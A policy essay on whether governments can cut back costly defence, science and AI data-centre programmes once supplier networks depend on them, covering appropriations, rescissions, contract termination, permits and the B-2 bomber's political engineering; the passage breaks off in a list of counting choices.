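# Cutting back costly AI compute and safety-critical programmes once suppliers depend on them

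## What it means to cut back a programme, and which programmes are at issue

Governments commit to technology programmes that run for decades and cost billions, such as bombers, particle accelerators, reactors and supercomputers. Some overrun their budgets, some turn out not to work, and some lose their purpose before they are finished. A legislature or an executive can then try to cut them back. According to a long-standing claim in American politics, it is usually too late by then, because the firms, workers and places that earn money from a programme (its supplier base) will defend it, and the politicians who need their votes will join in. If the claim is right, it should worry anyone who expects to restrain AI data centres later, once many more people earn a living from them.

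Franklin "Chuck" Spinney, a longtime analyst at the US Defense Department, did much to spread the claim. In *Defense Power Games*, Spinney (1990) wrote that it is "difficult, if not impossible, to turn off production lines" once a complex weapon has subcontractors all over the country. He was referring to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney's attempt the year before to stop the F-14 fighter and the V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft. Spinney blamed front-loading, which means understating a programme's full cost at the start to win approval, and political engineering, which means placing contracts in many constituencies to make the programme hard to cancel. He and Pierre Sprey, a weapons analyst who had worked on the design of the A-10 and F-16, later made a stronger claim in *Sleepwalking Into a Nuclear Arms Race with Russia*, which the watchdog group POGO republished. They predicted that money flowing into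 hundreds of congressional districts would make the modernisation of American nuclear forces an "unstoppable behemoth". As evidence they cited the F-35 fighter, which had kept its funding through years of delays and technical failures.

Taken literally, the claim is false. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993, with miles of tunnel already dug. The F-14 went out of production in the early 1990s, though the V-22 survived. Even Spinney's essay contains a counterexample. In 1982 John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy, told a seminar that it was "too late" to stop the build-up to a 600-ship fleet, because he and his colleagues had front-loaded the budget. By 1990 the Pentagon was planning for 488 ships, and Spinney remarked that events had proved Lehman wrong.

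The weaker claim worth testing is that an established supplier base makes stopping so politically damaging that politicians seldom do it, even when the case for stopping is good. How often they stop depends heavily on what counts as stopping.

### Five degrees of curtailment

Curtailment is any deliberate reduction of a programme by government, and it comes in degrees.

1. Charge more: make the programme dearer and let it continue. North Carolina has exempted data centres from sales tax on their electricity, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026), and repealing such an exemption would be a curtailment of this sort.
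2. Cap: set a limit on size or number. American planners wanted 200 M-X nuclear missiles in the early 1980s, and the country deployed 50.
3. Pause new work: leave existing projects alone and hold back the next ones, as New York's moratorium on data centres does.
4. Stop existing work: end a project that people are already building. The Pentagon did this in 1985 to the Sergeant York, an air-defence gun that performed badly.
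5. Dismantle: close down something that already operates. After Republicans won Congress in the 1994 election they abolished the Bureau of Mines, a federal science agency, an episode that Lewis (2002) recounts in a study of how American agencies end.

The order is only rough, since a steep enough charge will prevent more building than a generous cap, but the degrees hurt different people. A firm with a signed contract may lose little from a higher electricity tariff but nearly everything from a stop. A pause falls mainly on firms that have not yet hired anyone, so they have no workers to call a member of Congress. Construction crews are an exception, because they depend on new sites for work and feel a pause as soon as the current job ends. If supplier power works as Spinney described, resistance should be weak at the top of the list and fierce towards the bottom.

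The American defence budget of the 1980s shows that a legislature can refuse a great deal of money without ending programmes. By Spinney's count, the Pentagon cancelled only one major investment programme between 1983 and 1987, the Sergeant York gun, and it did so because the gun did not work well enough, not to save money. Over the same five years, Congress appropriated $305 billion less than the Pentagon's plan had assumed. The plan had the annual budget rising to $401 billion by 1987, but it reached only $286 billion. The services coped by buying fewer weapons each year and keeping old ones longer. The number of cancellations therefore understates Congress's control over spending. The shortfall overstates it, because the plan was closer to a wish list than a forecast, and the budget still doubled in cash terms between 1980 and 1987.

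### Who pays, and who can stop paying

Three kinds of programme are at issue, and they differ in what a government can withhold.

The government buys weapons and accelerators, usually as the only customer. In the United States the money depends on appropriations, the laws that let an agency spend a stated sum on a stated purpose. Most of the theory comes from programmes of this kind or close to it. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) analyses six of them: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, photovoltaics and synthetic fuels. It examines why officials start such programmes and what later pushes officials to continue, redirect or end them.

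Computing facilities such as the supercomputers at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories are also publicly funded, but their supplier base is structured differently. The government buys most of the machine at once, from a handful of firms, and installs it in one place. Many of the people who would miss it are the scientists who use it, and no one district has many scientists.

Data centres financed by private firms account for most of the current AI build-out. The government has no contract to end and no payments to stop for these, but it can refuse a permit, withdraw a tax break, ration grid connections or pass a law. Only the firms and their investors can stop paying, and some investors are uneasy. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which 52% of fund managers expected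 at least one of the large AI spenders to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to raise their capital spending. Such a cut would not be curtailment in the sense defined above, and it would be very weak evidence of whether a government could have imposed one.

The builders' motives probably differ too. A weapons contractor has a reason to consider congressional districts when choosing subcontractors, since Congress decides whether it gets paid. A data-centre developer needs land and electricity first, and any political support it gains may be more of a by-product. The two kinds of programme overlap, because states subsidise private data centres through the tax code and governments rent computing from the same firms, but they still differ in who controls the funding.

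### Two senses of "safety-critical"

A programme is safety-critical if its failure could kill many people, or if its purpose is to prevent such a failure. A breeder reactor is an example of the first kind and a reactor inspectorate of the second. The distinction matters here because supplier power has opposite consequences in the two cases. The public is worse off if contractors keep a dangerous reactor going after its engineers have lost faith in it, but better off if contractors protect the inspectors' budget during a round of cuts, whatever the contractors' motives.

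Some programmes fit both descriptions, and people disagree about which matters more. For example, supporters of the nuclear modernisation that Spinney and Sprey attacked believe it deters war, but the two critics thought it made war more likely. AI compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems) is harder to classify. A data centre that serves advertisements is not safety-critical in any useful sense, but it becomes so if its AI systems could cause deaths on a large scale, or if researchers use its chips to find out whether AI systems could do so.

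In Spinney's account of the 1980s, when money ran short the military services cut training, bought fewer spare parts and put off maintenance, but closed few production lines. They kept buying equipment while cutting the spending that kept it working and crews competent. If that pattern is general, spending with the most subcontractors is the most likely to survive budget cuts. Programmes meant to prevent disasters would then be more exposed, because protective work often consists of salaries and inspections and has few subcontractors.

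### How large the AI build-out is

The four largest American spenders on AI infrastructure are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives their expected 2026 capital expenditure as $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion. A larger figure, $828 billion, includes SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI. For comparison, the same article puts American defence spending this fiscal year at roughly $1 trillion. Capital expenditure is a loose measure of AI compute, since it also covers things like Amazon's warehouses, and some of the money is spent outside the United States.

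The speed of spending growth matters as much as the amount, because suppliers take time to become established. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the four firms' spending has nearly tripled in two years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a commentator's running tally of company guidance, puts their combined planned spending for 2026 at a little over $640 billion in January and $720–745 billion in July. By October the top of the range had fallen to $740 billion, after Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

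The buildings have grown to match. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from a research organisation that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, lists New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built and Anthropic uses, as the largest operating site, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2 follows at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The site figures are estimates of the power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be reversed. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing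 the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that each of the biggest sites costs tens of billions of dollars, which is comparable to the price of a major weapons programme.

### Concentrated gains and shared costs

Distributive politics is the study of how legislators divide spending that benefits particular places and that everyone pays for. *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) gave the field one of its founding models, but simple arithmetic is enough to explain the basic idea.

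Suppose a programme costs $4.35 billion and taxpayers in all 435 districts of the House of Representatives share the bill equally. Each district pays $10 million, or about $13 a person. If the contracts are split evenly among 100 districts, each of those receives $43.5 million. Taxpayers hardly notice the $13 and are unlikely to write to Congress about it. Fewer people gain from the contracts, but they care more, and if a factory might close, its workers, its owners and the mayor will all write.

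This does not yet win a vote, because 335 districts still pay in and get nothing back. The programme's friends have to trade votes with other members, rely on the losers' indifference, or spread the contracts further. Spreading has a price of its own. With contracts in 300 districts each one receives $14.5 million, so a comfortable majority comes out ahead, but by $4.5 million apiece where the original hundred had been ahead by $33.5 million. The coalition gets wider and each member's reason to fight for it gets thinner. (The arithmetic also flatters the contracts, since workers have to do something for the money and many could have found other jobs.)

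Data centres partly fit this pattern. A Louisiana development official quoted by OPB puts the five-year yield of Meta's site in Richland Parish at $1.3 billion in pay for construction workers and almost $1 billion in taxes, a large sum for one rural parish. The costs are spread much more widely. The independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for the Mid-Atlantic region, attributed $9.3 billion of a single year's rise in electricity prices to demand from data centres, according to Lawfare, a legal and policy publication.

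The fit is imperfect for two reasons. People notice an electricity bill more than they notice $13 of federal tax, and some of the burdens, such as water use and lost farmland, fall on the same places that receive the wages. Allen and Baustin (2026), in *What Most Battleground House Districts Have In Common*, counted about 1,500 data centres planned or under construction in 232 congressional districts, more than half the House and almost evenly split between the parties. A defence contractor would want its work spread that widely. But Allen and Baustin also describe a backlash that has turned local officials out of office, so having data centres in a district evidently doesn't guarantee support there.

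### What would count as evidence

A single cancellation would disprove the claim that these programmes cannot be cut back, but not the claim that they seldom are. The strongest evidence for the second claim would be programmes that the executive tried to end for good reasons but legislators rescued, if contracts predicted the legislators' votes better than party, ideology or honest belief in the programme did. The evidence would be stronger still if members changed their votes when contracts arrived or left.

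A programme's survival alone is much weaker evidence of its suppliers' influence. *The Many Lines of Defense*, an article on the political economy of American weapons buying, describes a shifting balance among the firms that build weapons, the military services that want them and the legislators who fund them. A bomber may survive because the Air Force wants it badly, with little help from its subcontractors.

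The cancellations that should count most against the claim are those made late, after the contracts had spread and over the suppliers' organised objections. Ending a programme while it is still a design study proves almost nothing. Legislators voting against spending in their own districts would also count against the claim, as would general rates of survival, to a lesser degree. Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, found that Congress commonly restructures or terminates federal programmes. Government programmes in general are therefore not permanent. But this is only indirect evidence about programmes with a network of subcontractors like a bomber's, because an agency is not a production line and many federal programmes have no such network. Each result also applies mainly to the degree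 of curtailment it measured, so a record of failed attempts to close production lines is a poor guide to whether a state can pause new permits.

The success rate of attempted cuts will tend to make suppliers seem easier to beat than they are, and counting votes can't fully correct for this. A defence secretary who expects to lose will often not propose the cut, so there is no attempt to record. The attempts that are made are probably aimed at programmes that already looked weak.

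## The legal means of stopping a programme

The simplest way to stop a programme that the US government pays for is to deny it funding for another year. Money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, which needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so in principle any one of the three can end a programme by withholding approval. The cut takes effect when the new fiscal year starts on 1 October. Congress can reverse it a year later if the contractor hasn't dismissed the workforce by then.

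In practice the programme is one line in a very large bill. To remove it, opponents need a simple majority for an amendment in one chamber, and must then keep the line out when the two chambers settle their differences. The bill as a whole normally needs 60 of the 100 senators, because 41 can block a vote by filibuster. Even if Congress refuses new money, a factory may run for some time on earlier appropriations, which usually remain available for three years for weapons and five for ships.

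Congress can instead leave the money in place but attach a spending rider, a condition that typically forbids using the money for a stated purpose. A rider needs the same votes as the bill that carries it and usually lapses with that bill, so its supporters have to pass it again the next year. In 1985 Congress used a rider to stop the Air Force testing a new anti-satellite missile against objects in space. Congress renewed the ban, and the Air Force gave up the missile in 1988.

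Riders can also protect programmes. In 2025 the Pentagon proposed cancelling the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft. Congress rejected the cancellation in its defence funding for fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs FY26 Funding Package to End Partial Shutdown*. A House defence policy bill listed on Bill Sponsor included a ban on spending to terminate the contract or shut down the production line.

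A president can threaten to veto a spending bill at any time, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. But the president must accept or reject the whole bill, because in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let presidents cancel single items. Funding for the E-7 aircraft came in a package that also paid for housing, transport, health and education and ended a partial government shutdown, so vetoing it to stop one programme would have made no sense. Threats work better while legislators can still drop the item quietly, as they did in 2009 after President Obama threatened to veto a bill that funded more F-22 fighters.

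### Taking money back

An executive impounds money when it refuses to spend, or delays spending, funds that the legislature has appropriated. After President Nixon impounded money for programmes he disliked, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which lets a president propose a cancellation (a rescission) and withhold the money while Congress considers it. Congress has 45 days of continuous session to approve the rescission, which takes only a simple majority in each chamber because the filibuster does not apply. If Congress does nothing, the president must release the money and may not propose the same rescission again.

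Presidents have rarely cancelled much funding through this procedure. President Trump proposed $9.4 billion of rescissions in May 2025 and signed the resulting law in July. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) describes this as the first success of its kind since 1992.

In a "pocket rescission", the president tries to cancel funding without Congress's agreement by sending the proposal so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out that inaction by Congress normally frees the money but here cancels it. On 28 August 2025 Trump used a pocket rescission on $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The 45 days ran until 23 October, as GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) notes, but the money expired at the end of September.

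GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, considers pocket rescissions illegal, while the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) considers them lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), a companion paper, traces the dispute to one sentence of the act. Money proposed for rescission "shall be made available for obligation" (that is, for commitment to a contract or grant) unless Congress rescinds it within the 45 days. GAO argues that nobody can make expired money available, so the president must release the money while agencies still have time to commit it. OMB answers that the sentence sets no release date before the 45th day. It adds that the next section of the act forbids temporary deferrals from running into a new fiscal year, but that Congress put no such limit on rescissions. OMB has a fair point about the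 drafting, but its reading would let a president cancel any uncommitted annual money by waiting until late August, and the requirement that Congress agree would then mean very little.

The courts have not settled the question. A district judge ordered the administration to commit the foreign aid, and the Supreme Court suspended that order on 26 September 2025. In the passage SCOTUSblog quotes, the Supreme Court found that the government had made "a sufficient showing", at an early stage, that the act barred the aid groups from suing. The justices also gave weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*.

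If recipients can't sue, enforcement falls to the head of GAO, who has to wait 25 days before going to court. Trump sent his second pocket rescission on 25 September 2026, five days before the money expired. It covered about $800 million in 11 accounts, mostly for domestic programmes. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) repeated the objection four days later. Hood-Nuño (2026) reported in *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* that a federal judge then suspended the expiry of nearly $56 million in housing grants while a lawsuit proceeds. By 7 October no court had upheld a pocket rescission on the merits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, an advocacy paper against the practice.

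Whatever the courts decide, this method is poorly suited to stopping a production line. It applies only to money that an agency has not yet committed, and the Pentagon commits the money when it signs a contract. Grants and operating budgets that agencies commit late in the year, including some that pay for safety inspections, are easier to cut this way.

### The cost-breach review

Congress has tried to make cancellation the default for weapons programmes that run badly over budget. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, a programme is in "critical" breach when its cost per unit rises at least 25% above its current baseline or 50% above its original one. The Defense Secretary must then end the programme or certify within 60 days that it is essential to national security and meets other conditions. The decision does not go to a vote. The rule's heading in the US Code, published on govinfo, includes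 the words "presumption of program termination".

Defence secretaries have often overcome the presumption of termination. In July 2024 the Pentagon certified Sentinel, the new land-based nuclear missile, although its estimated cost had risen 81% to about $141 billion. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* objects to this power to save a programme. But the Pentagon declined to certify a Navy missile-defence system in 2001 and an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, and both were cancelled.

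More than half of the Nunn-McCurdy breaches in reports from 2012 to 2021 came during production, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. This timing helps the contractors because the subcontractors are in place by then.

Capping a programme by cutting its order can trigger a review that might end it, because one version of unit cost includes development. Suppose the Air Force spends $10 billion developing an aircraft and plans to buy 100 at $100 million each. The unit cost is $200 million. If Congress halves the order, the same $10 billion is spread over 50 aircraft and the unit cost becomes $300 million, a 50% rise without any overspending. The Congressional Research Service attributes some breaches to smaller orders.

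### Ending the contract

Termination for convenience is the US government's right to end a contract even when the contractor is not at fault, provided it pays the costs incurred. A contracting officer sends a notice, and the contractor has to stop the work and cancel the related subcontracts. Termination needs no vote and can happen in a day. Courts rarely interfere unless the contractor shows that the government acted in bad faith or abused its discretion. The two sides can agree to reinstate the contract, though that becomes less useful as the workforce disperses.

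The contractor gets the agreed price for finished goods, its costs on unfinished ones, a reasonable profit on work done, and the expense of winding up, including settlements with subcontractors, but no profit on work it hasn't done. If a company has a fixed-price contract for ten satellites at $100 million each, and has delivered two and spent $300 million on the rest when the termination notice arrives, the government owes it $200 million for the two delivered, $300 million in costs, perhaps $30 million in profit on that work, and $20 million for winding up. The total is $550 million on a $1 billion contract.

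A contractor that would have lost money on the full contract is paid less. If finishing all ten satellites would have cost $1.25 billion, the rules multiply the $300 million by 0.8, the ratio of price to full cost, and remove the profit, which reduces the bill to $460 million.

Terminating a contract saves much less than the contract's face value, and officials can badly misjudge the saving. GAO found that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, relied on incorrect estimates when it claimed to have saved $110 billion by terminating contracts, grants and leases (Lyskawa, *GAO Pans DOGE's Savings Claims, Ethics Practices*, 2026). Congress may also pay for an orderly closure, as it did with $640 million for the Super Collider (AIP, *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC*, 1993).

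The government can instead terminate for default, on the ground that the contractor has failed to meet its obligations. It then owes nothing for work it has not accepted, can demand the return of advance payments and can charge the contractor for the extra cost of buying elsewhere. If a court later finds the termination unjustified, it normally counts as a termination for convenience, and the government has to pay the contractor on that basis.

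In January 1991 the Navy terminated its contract for the A-12, a carrier-based stealth attack aircraft, for default, after Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused to rescue the programme. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics had won the $4.8 billion fixed-price development contract in 1988 and were soon late and over budget. The Navy demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies sued, arguing among other things that the government had withheld knowledge about stealth that it had gained from earlier secret aircraft.

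A trial court treated the termination as one for convenience and awarded the companies $1.2 billion. An appeals court reversed that in 1999, and litigation continued for another decade. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not resolve the stealth argument without exposing military secrets, so they should leave both sides where they had stood when the suit began. In a January 2014 settlement, Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, and General Dynamics each gave the Navy about $200 million in aircraft or credits.

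The Navy waited 23 years to recover less than a third of its original demand, before counting interest. That was still better than the trial court's award, which would have required it to pay $1.2 billion. The burden of terminating for default was mostly lawyers' time and two decades of uncertainty over whether the government would receive a billion dollars or have to pay that much. The litigation did not revive the aircraft, since work had stopped in 1991.

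### Projects the government does not pay for

Against privately financed data centres, governments have other means, spread over several levels of authority.

| Means | Who acts | Speed | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City or county boards, usually by simple majority; sometimes voters | Weeks to months | A new vote, or a court order |
| Grid connection and electricity tariffs | Utilities and state regulators | Months to years | A new regulatory order |
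| Tax breaks | State legislature and governor, or a local government | Often the next tax year | A new law or local vote |
| Import duties on chips | The president, after a Commerce Department investigation | Up to about a year | A presidential proclamation |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Days, if it chooses | Another rule |
| Direct prohibition | Congress and the president, or a state legislature and governor | Months to years | Repeal, or an expiry date in the law |

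A local government's power to block a data centre depends on its zoning code. If the code allows data centres "by right", officials must issue a permit when the plans meet the written standards, but elected members can refuse a project that needs rezoning or a special permit. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, stopped allowing new ones by right in March 2025, so its elected members can now refuse them.

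A utility usually has a duty to serve customers in its area, so regulators find it easier to set terms for a connection than to forbid it. In 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered large new data centres in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. The rule deters speculative requests and protects other customers, but it doesn't stop a developer that can afford the charge.

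Withdrawing a tax break is a weaker way to stop a project, because the project remains legal. Virginia's Senate proposed ending the state's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment in 2027, eight years early, according to *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm Troutman. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gave themselves a say over tax support for future large projects.

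Trade measures give the federal executive its fastest options. An import duty raises the price of chips for American data centres. An export control keeps chips out of foreign data centres but does not restrict American ones, and may even make chips easier for them to get. A new administration can undo either measure just as quickly. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the system, two days before most companies had to comply.

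Only a prohibition stops private construction outright. State moratoria are the mildest version. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would impose a national halt on sites of 20 megawatts or more. A federal ban would need a majority in the House, normally 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature.

### Permits already granted

New restrictions often exempt projects that already exist or hold permits, a practice known as grandfathering. Politicians sometimes do this to reduce opposition and sometimes because the law requires it.

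The main legal protection is the doctrine of vested rights, which varies by state. In most states, a developer who has a valid building permit and has spent or built substantially in reliance on it may finish under the old rules. Filing an application is usually not enough, though a few states, including Washington, apply the rules in force on the day the developer files a complete one. In a 1976 case, the company Avco had spent more than $2 million on grading, roads and drains for a housing development on the California coast, with local approval, but had no building permits when a new coastal law took effect. The state's supreme court held that Avco had no vested right to build. California later let cities sign agreements that freeze the rules for a particular project, and other states have similar laws.

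A single clause in a moratorium can affect whether a project goes ahead. In Oldham County, Kentucky, a draft of the data-centre moratorium exempted applications that developers had already submitted. Troutman recounts that the county dropped the exemption, and a developer who had applied to build a 100-megawatt site gave up. Developers elsewhere can respond by starting to build early, so a long public debate about a moratorium may speed up some of the construction the moratorium is meant to prevent.

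Developers can also claim that a restriction amounts to a taking of their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation". If such a claim succeeds, the government usually has to pay, but the restriction stays in force. Since *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court has weighed the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action. In *Lucas* (1992), it held that a rule destroying all of a property's economic value is nearly always a taking. A ban on data centres usually wouldn't meet that test, because the land could still be used for something else, such as a warehouse. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking, but suggested that moratoria of more than a year deserve special scepticism.

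An owner's claim for compensation is strongest for a finished building full of equipment, where the investment is large and the owner relied on a permit, but even then the owner may lose. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban that closed an existing brickyard, although the owner said it cut his land's value from $800,000 to $60,000. Modern courts would probably examine such a loss more closely. If a site has no permits, a state can often forbid construction and owe nothing. When the federal government cancels its own weapon, however, it pays the contractor's costs even if it had good reason to cancel.

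### Who wins when nobody acts

Opponents of a publicly funded programme can stop it by blocking its money, because it needs repeated approval. A private data centre, once permitted, keeps running unless someone acts, so its defenders can protect it by blocking legislation. Half the House or 41 senators can block a federal ban, and if the president vetoes one, just over a third of either chamber can sustain the veto. Suppliers may well be able to assemble that many votes even if they could never have won a majority for the project itself.

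This contrast is weaker in practice because Congress seldom finishes its budget on time. Instead, it passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which keeps existing activities going at roughly the previous year's rate. For fiscal 2025, a continuing resolution covered all 12 regular spending bills for the full year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions*. For fiscal 2027, Congress had finished none of the 12 when it passed an extension to 11 December (Khaleej Times, *Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before US midterm elections*, 2026). By the end of November, senators were expecting another extension, into February or March, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

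An opponent who blocks the regular spending bill tends to get another year of the programme, because a stopgap bill keeps funding it. Blocking the stopgap as well would shut down the agencies and cause widespread harm, and the programme would often survive because contractors can keep working with money the government has already committed.

Stopgaps treat new programmes differently. They typically prohibit activities that had no funding the year before, as the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* explains. Before fiscal 2018 the Pentagon identified about 75 weapons programmes that such a ban would delay, according to a Congressional Research Service paper. Congress can write exceptions, and the White House has requested one for its Golden Dome missile defence in the next stopgap. Without an exception, deadlock protects programmes that already have many suppliers while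 holding back new ones that have few.

Private projects go through a similar change. Before a data centre has its permits and grid connection, the developer needs approval, and a county board can stop the project by declining to vote. Once the data centre has both, opponents need the votes to stop it. A large campus may go through this change more than once, because later phases often need their own permits and power. A county that can no longer stop the first building may therefore still be able to stop a later one.

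## How suppliers turn into political support

A weapon that needs new money every year needs continuing support in Congress. According to Spinney, efforts to win that support start before most of the suppliers have a contract.

### A low first bill

Front-loading is possible because Congress pays for one year at a time while the Pentagon plans five years ahead. Spinney argued that Pentagon planners in the 1970s and 1980s made the later years look affordable by assuming that the total budget would grow faster than before, that spending on new weapons would grow faster than the cost of running the armed forces, and that each weapon would get cheaper as factories built more of them. These assumptions let planners include far more programmes than later budgets will cover. Each programme starts at a low rate of production, with its most expensive years scheduled for later.

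The F-15 fighter shows how large the error could be. The plan for 1983 to 1987 projected that production would rise from 42 to 96 aircraft a year and that the price of each would fall by 26% after inflation. Congress paid for 207 of the 390 planned aircraft. In 1987 the factory was still building 42 a year, at a price 4% higher than in 1983.

Spinney believed that the planners often understated costs on purpose. The figures alone can't prove this, since an honest optimist would have produced a similar plan. The political effect is much the same either way, because Congress learns the full price only after the contractors have hired people.

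Secrecy delayed news of the B-2 stealth bomber's cost even longer. When the Air Force presented the $70 billion programme to the House Armed Services Committee in 1989, its yearly cost was expected to reach $8 billion, and the chairman, Les Aspin, saw "no chance" that Congress would approve that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Has 'Sticker Shock' Over B-2*. By then the government had spent $22 billion on research and development and paid for 13 aircraft.

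A bill that arrives late also strengthens the argument for finishing a programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Northrop Practically Telling and Showing All to Salvage the B-2* reports figures that the B-2's director, Major General Richard Scofield, gave reporters in 1990. The Air Force had spent $26.7 billion of the $62 billion it needed for 75 aircraft. Scofield suggested that stopping at 15 would save little, because the total would still reach $35.4 billion, including closure costs. By his figures, it would have saved $26.6 billion, about three-quarters of the money not yet spent. But the other 60 bombers would have cost about $440 million each, against nearly $2.4 billion each for a fleet of 15, and a legislator looking for a reason to continue could honestly call that a bargain.

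### From contracts to votes

Political engineering is supposed to make legislators look for such a reason, because voters who depend on the money will press Congress to keep paying. Spinney thought it also influenced which weapons the Pentagon chose. A complicated aircraft has more subsystems than a simple one, so there are more subcontracts to hand out. Its cost is also harder to predict, which makes it easier to front-load.

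A prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract, also has ordinary reasons to spread work. *Subcontracting in Federal Spending* (Park, Zhou and Zubairy, 2026) describes an $88 million order for aircraft structures that Boeing held in St. Louis. Boeing passed on about a quarter of it, and the ten largest subcontractors were in eight states. Some of those firms presumably made the part best or cheapest. Federal rules also encourage spreading work, because a contractor seeking an order above $750,000 has to submit a plan for using small businesses and other favoured kinds of firm. Having subcontractors in many states is therefore poor evidence of political intent.

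How a company uses the locations of its suppliers is better evidence. In July 1989, as opponents of the B-2 gathered votes, Northrop released formerly classified figures on the jobs and profits at risk in each part of the country. Ron Dellums, the California Democrat leading the effort to cancel the bomber, complained that its backers were selling it geographically. In 2016 the Air Force named seven suppliers of the B-2's successor, the B-21, while keeping most of the programme secret. The Project On Government Oversight concluded that the Air Force was spreading the work across many states and districts to win broad political support. It also objected that if national security required secrecy, the subcontractor list should have been secret too.

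In the spring of 1989, Northrop and other contractors prepared to warn thousands of B-2 employees that they might lose their jobs unless the programme received almost $300 million more for research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of Employees to Be Told Jobs Depend on Funding* (1989). A 60-day layoff notice is a legal formality, but it also gives workers a reason to call their member of Congress. Unions also lobby for programmes, as the machinists' union did for the F-22 fighter in 2009, alongside Lockheed Martin.

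Members of Congress don't always respond in line with their general views on defence. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress Feels Pressure to Save Defense Jobs* recounts that Esteban Torres, a liberal Democrat from the Los Angeles area, wanted roughly half of the planned B-2 fleet when critics wanted to stop at 15. His district had about 10,000 defence-related jobs. The article also lists Dellums among the liberals who defended some weapons work.

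Local interest alone rarely produces a majority, so legislators trade votes. A legislator with no stake in a bomber may vote for it in return for help with a shipyard or a dam. These trades are seldom written down. A large spending bill makes them easier by putting many local interests into one vote.

Trading can also set suppliers against each other. In 1989 a House subcommittee voted 11 to 7 to take $300 million from B-2 research to restore the V-22, which Cheney was trying to cancel. Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania led the move, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs Cuts in Stealth Research*. His district included the Boeing plant that worked on the V-22. He promised to seek the bomber's money back in the full committee, evidently to avoid making enemies of its supporters. But when the total budget is fixed, that money has to come from another programme.

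### Where the 383 districts came from

Writers on political engineering often cite the claim that B-2 work reached 46 states and 383 of the 435 House districts. Spinney used it in 1990, citing a USA Today article of 26 July 1989 and attributing the figures to Northrop. They therefore trace back to the company that was trying to save the aircraft. Multinational Monitor repeated both figures in 1997, but they can't have described the programme by then, because the planned fleet had shrunk from 132 aircraft to 21 and the states had redrawn their districts after the 1990 census.

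On the day of the USA Today article, the House voted 257 to 160 to halt B-2 production until the Air Force found a cheaper plan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes Halt to Building B-2s* (1989). If Northrop's count was right, only 52 districts had no B-2 work, so at least 205 of the members who voted for the halt represented districts with B-2 work. *Political Engineering and Defense Contracts in the United States* (Opalo, 2015) quotes the journalist James Fallows, who wrote in The Atlantic that the bomber's critics "got nowhere" once the spread of the work became clear, but the House vote doesn't support his account.

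The bomber's suppliers may still have helped limit the cut. Dellums's proposal to cancel the bomber lost by 279 to 144, partly because Aspin had offered the milder halt, which left about $1.9 billion for research and might not have delayed production. Even so, at least 92 members voted to end a programme that, by Northrop's count, employed their constituents. Those constituents had had little time to protest before the vote, but the House again refused to fund more bombers the following summer.

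A company makes such a count by listing its suppliers, matching each address to a congressional district and counting every district with at least one entry. The total depends on several choices:

- whether a small order counts the same as a factory
- whether to include the suppliers' own suppliers
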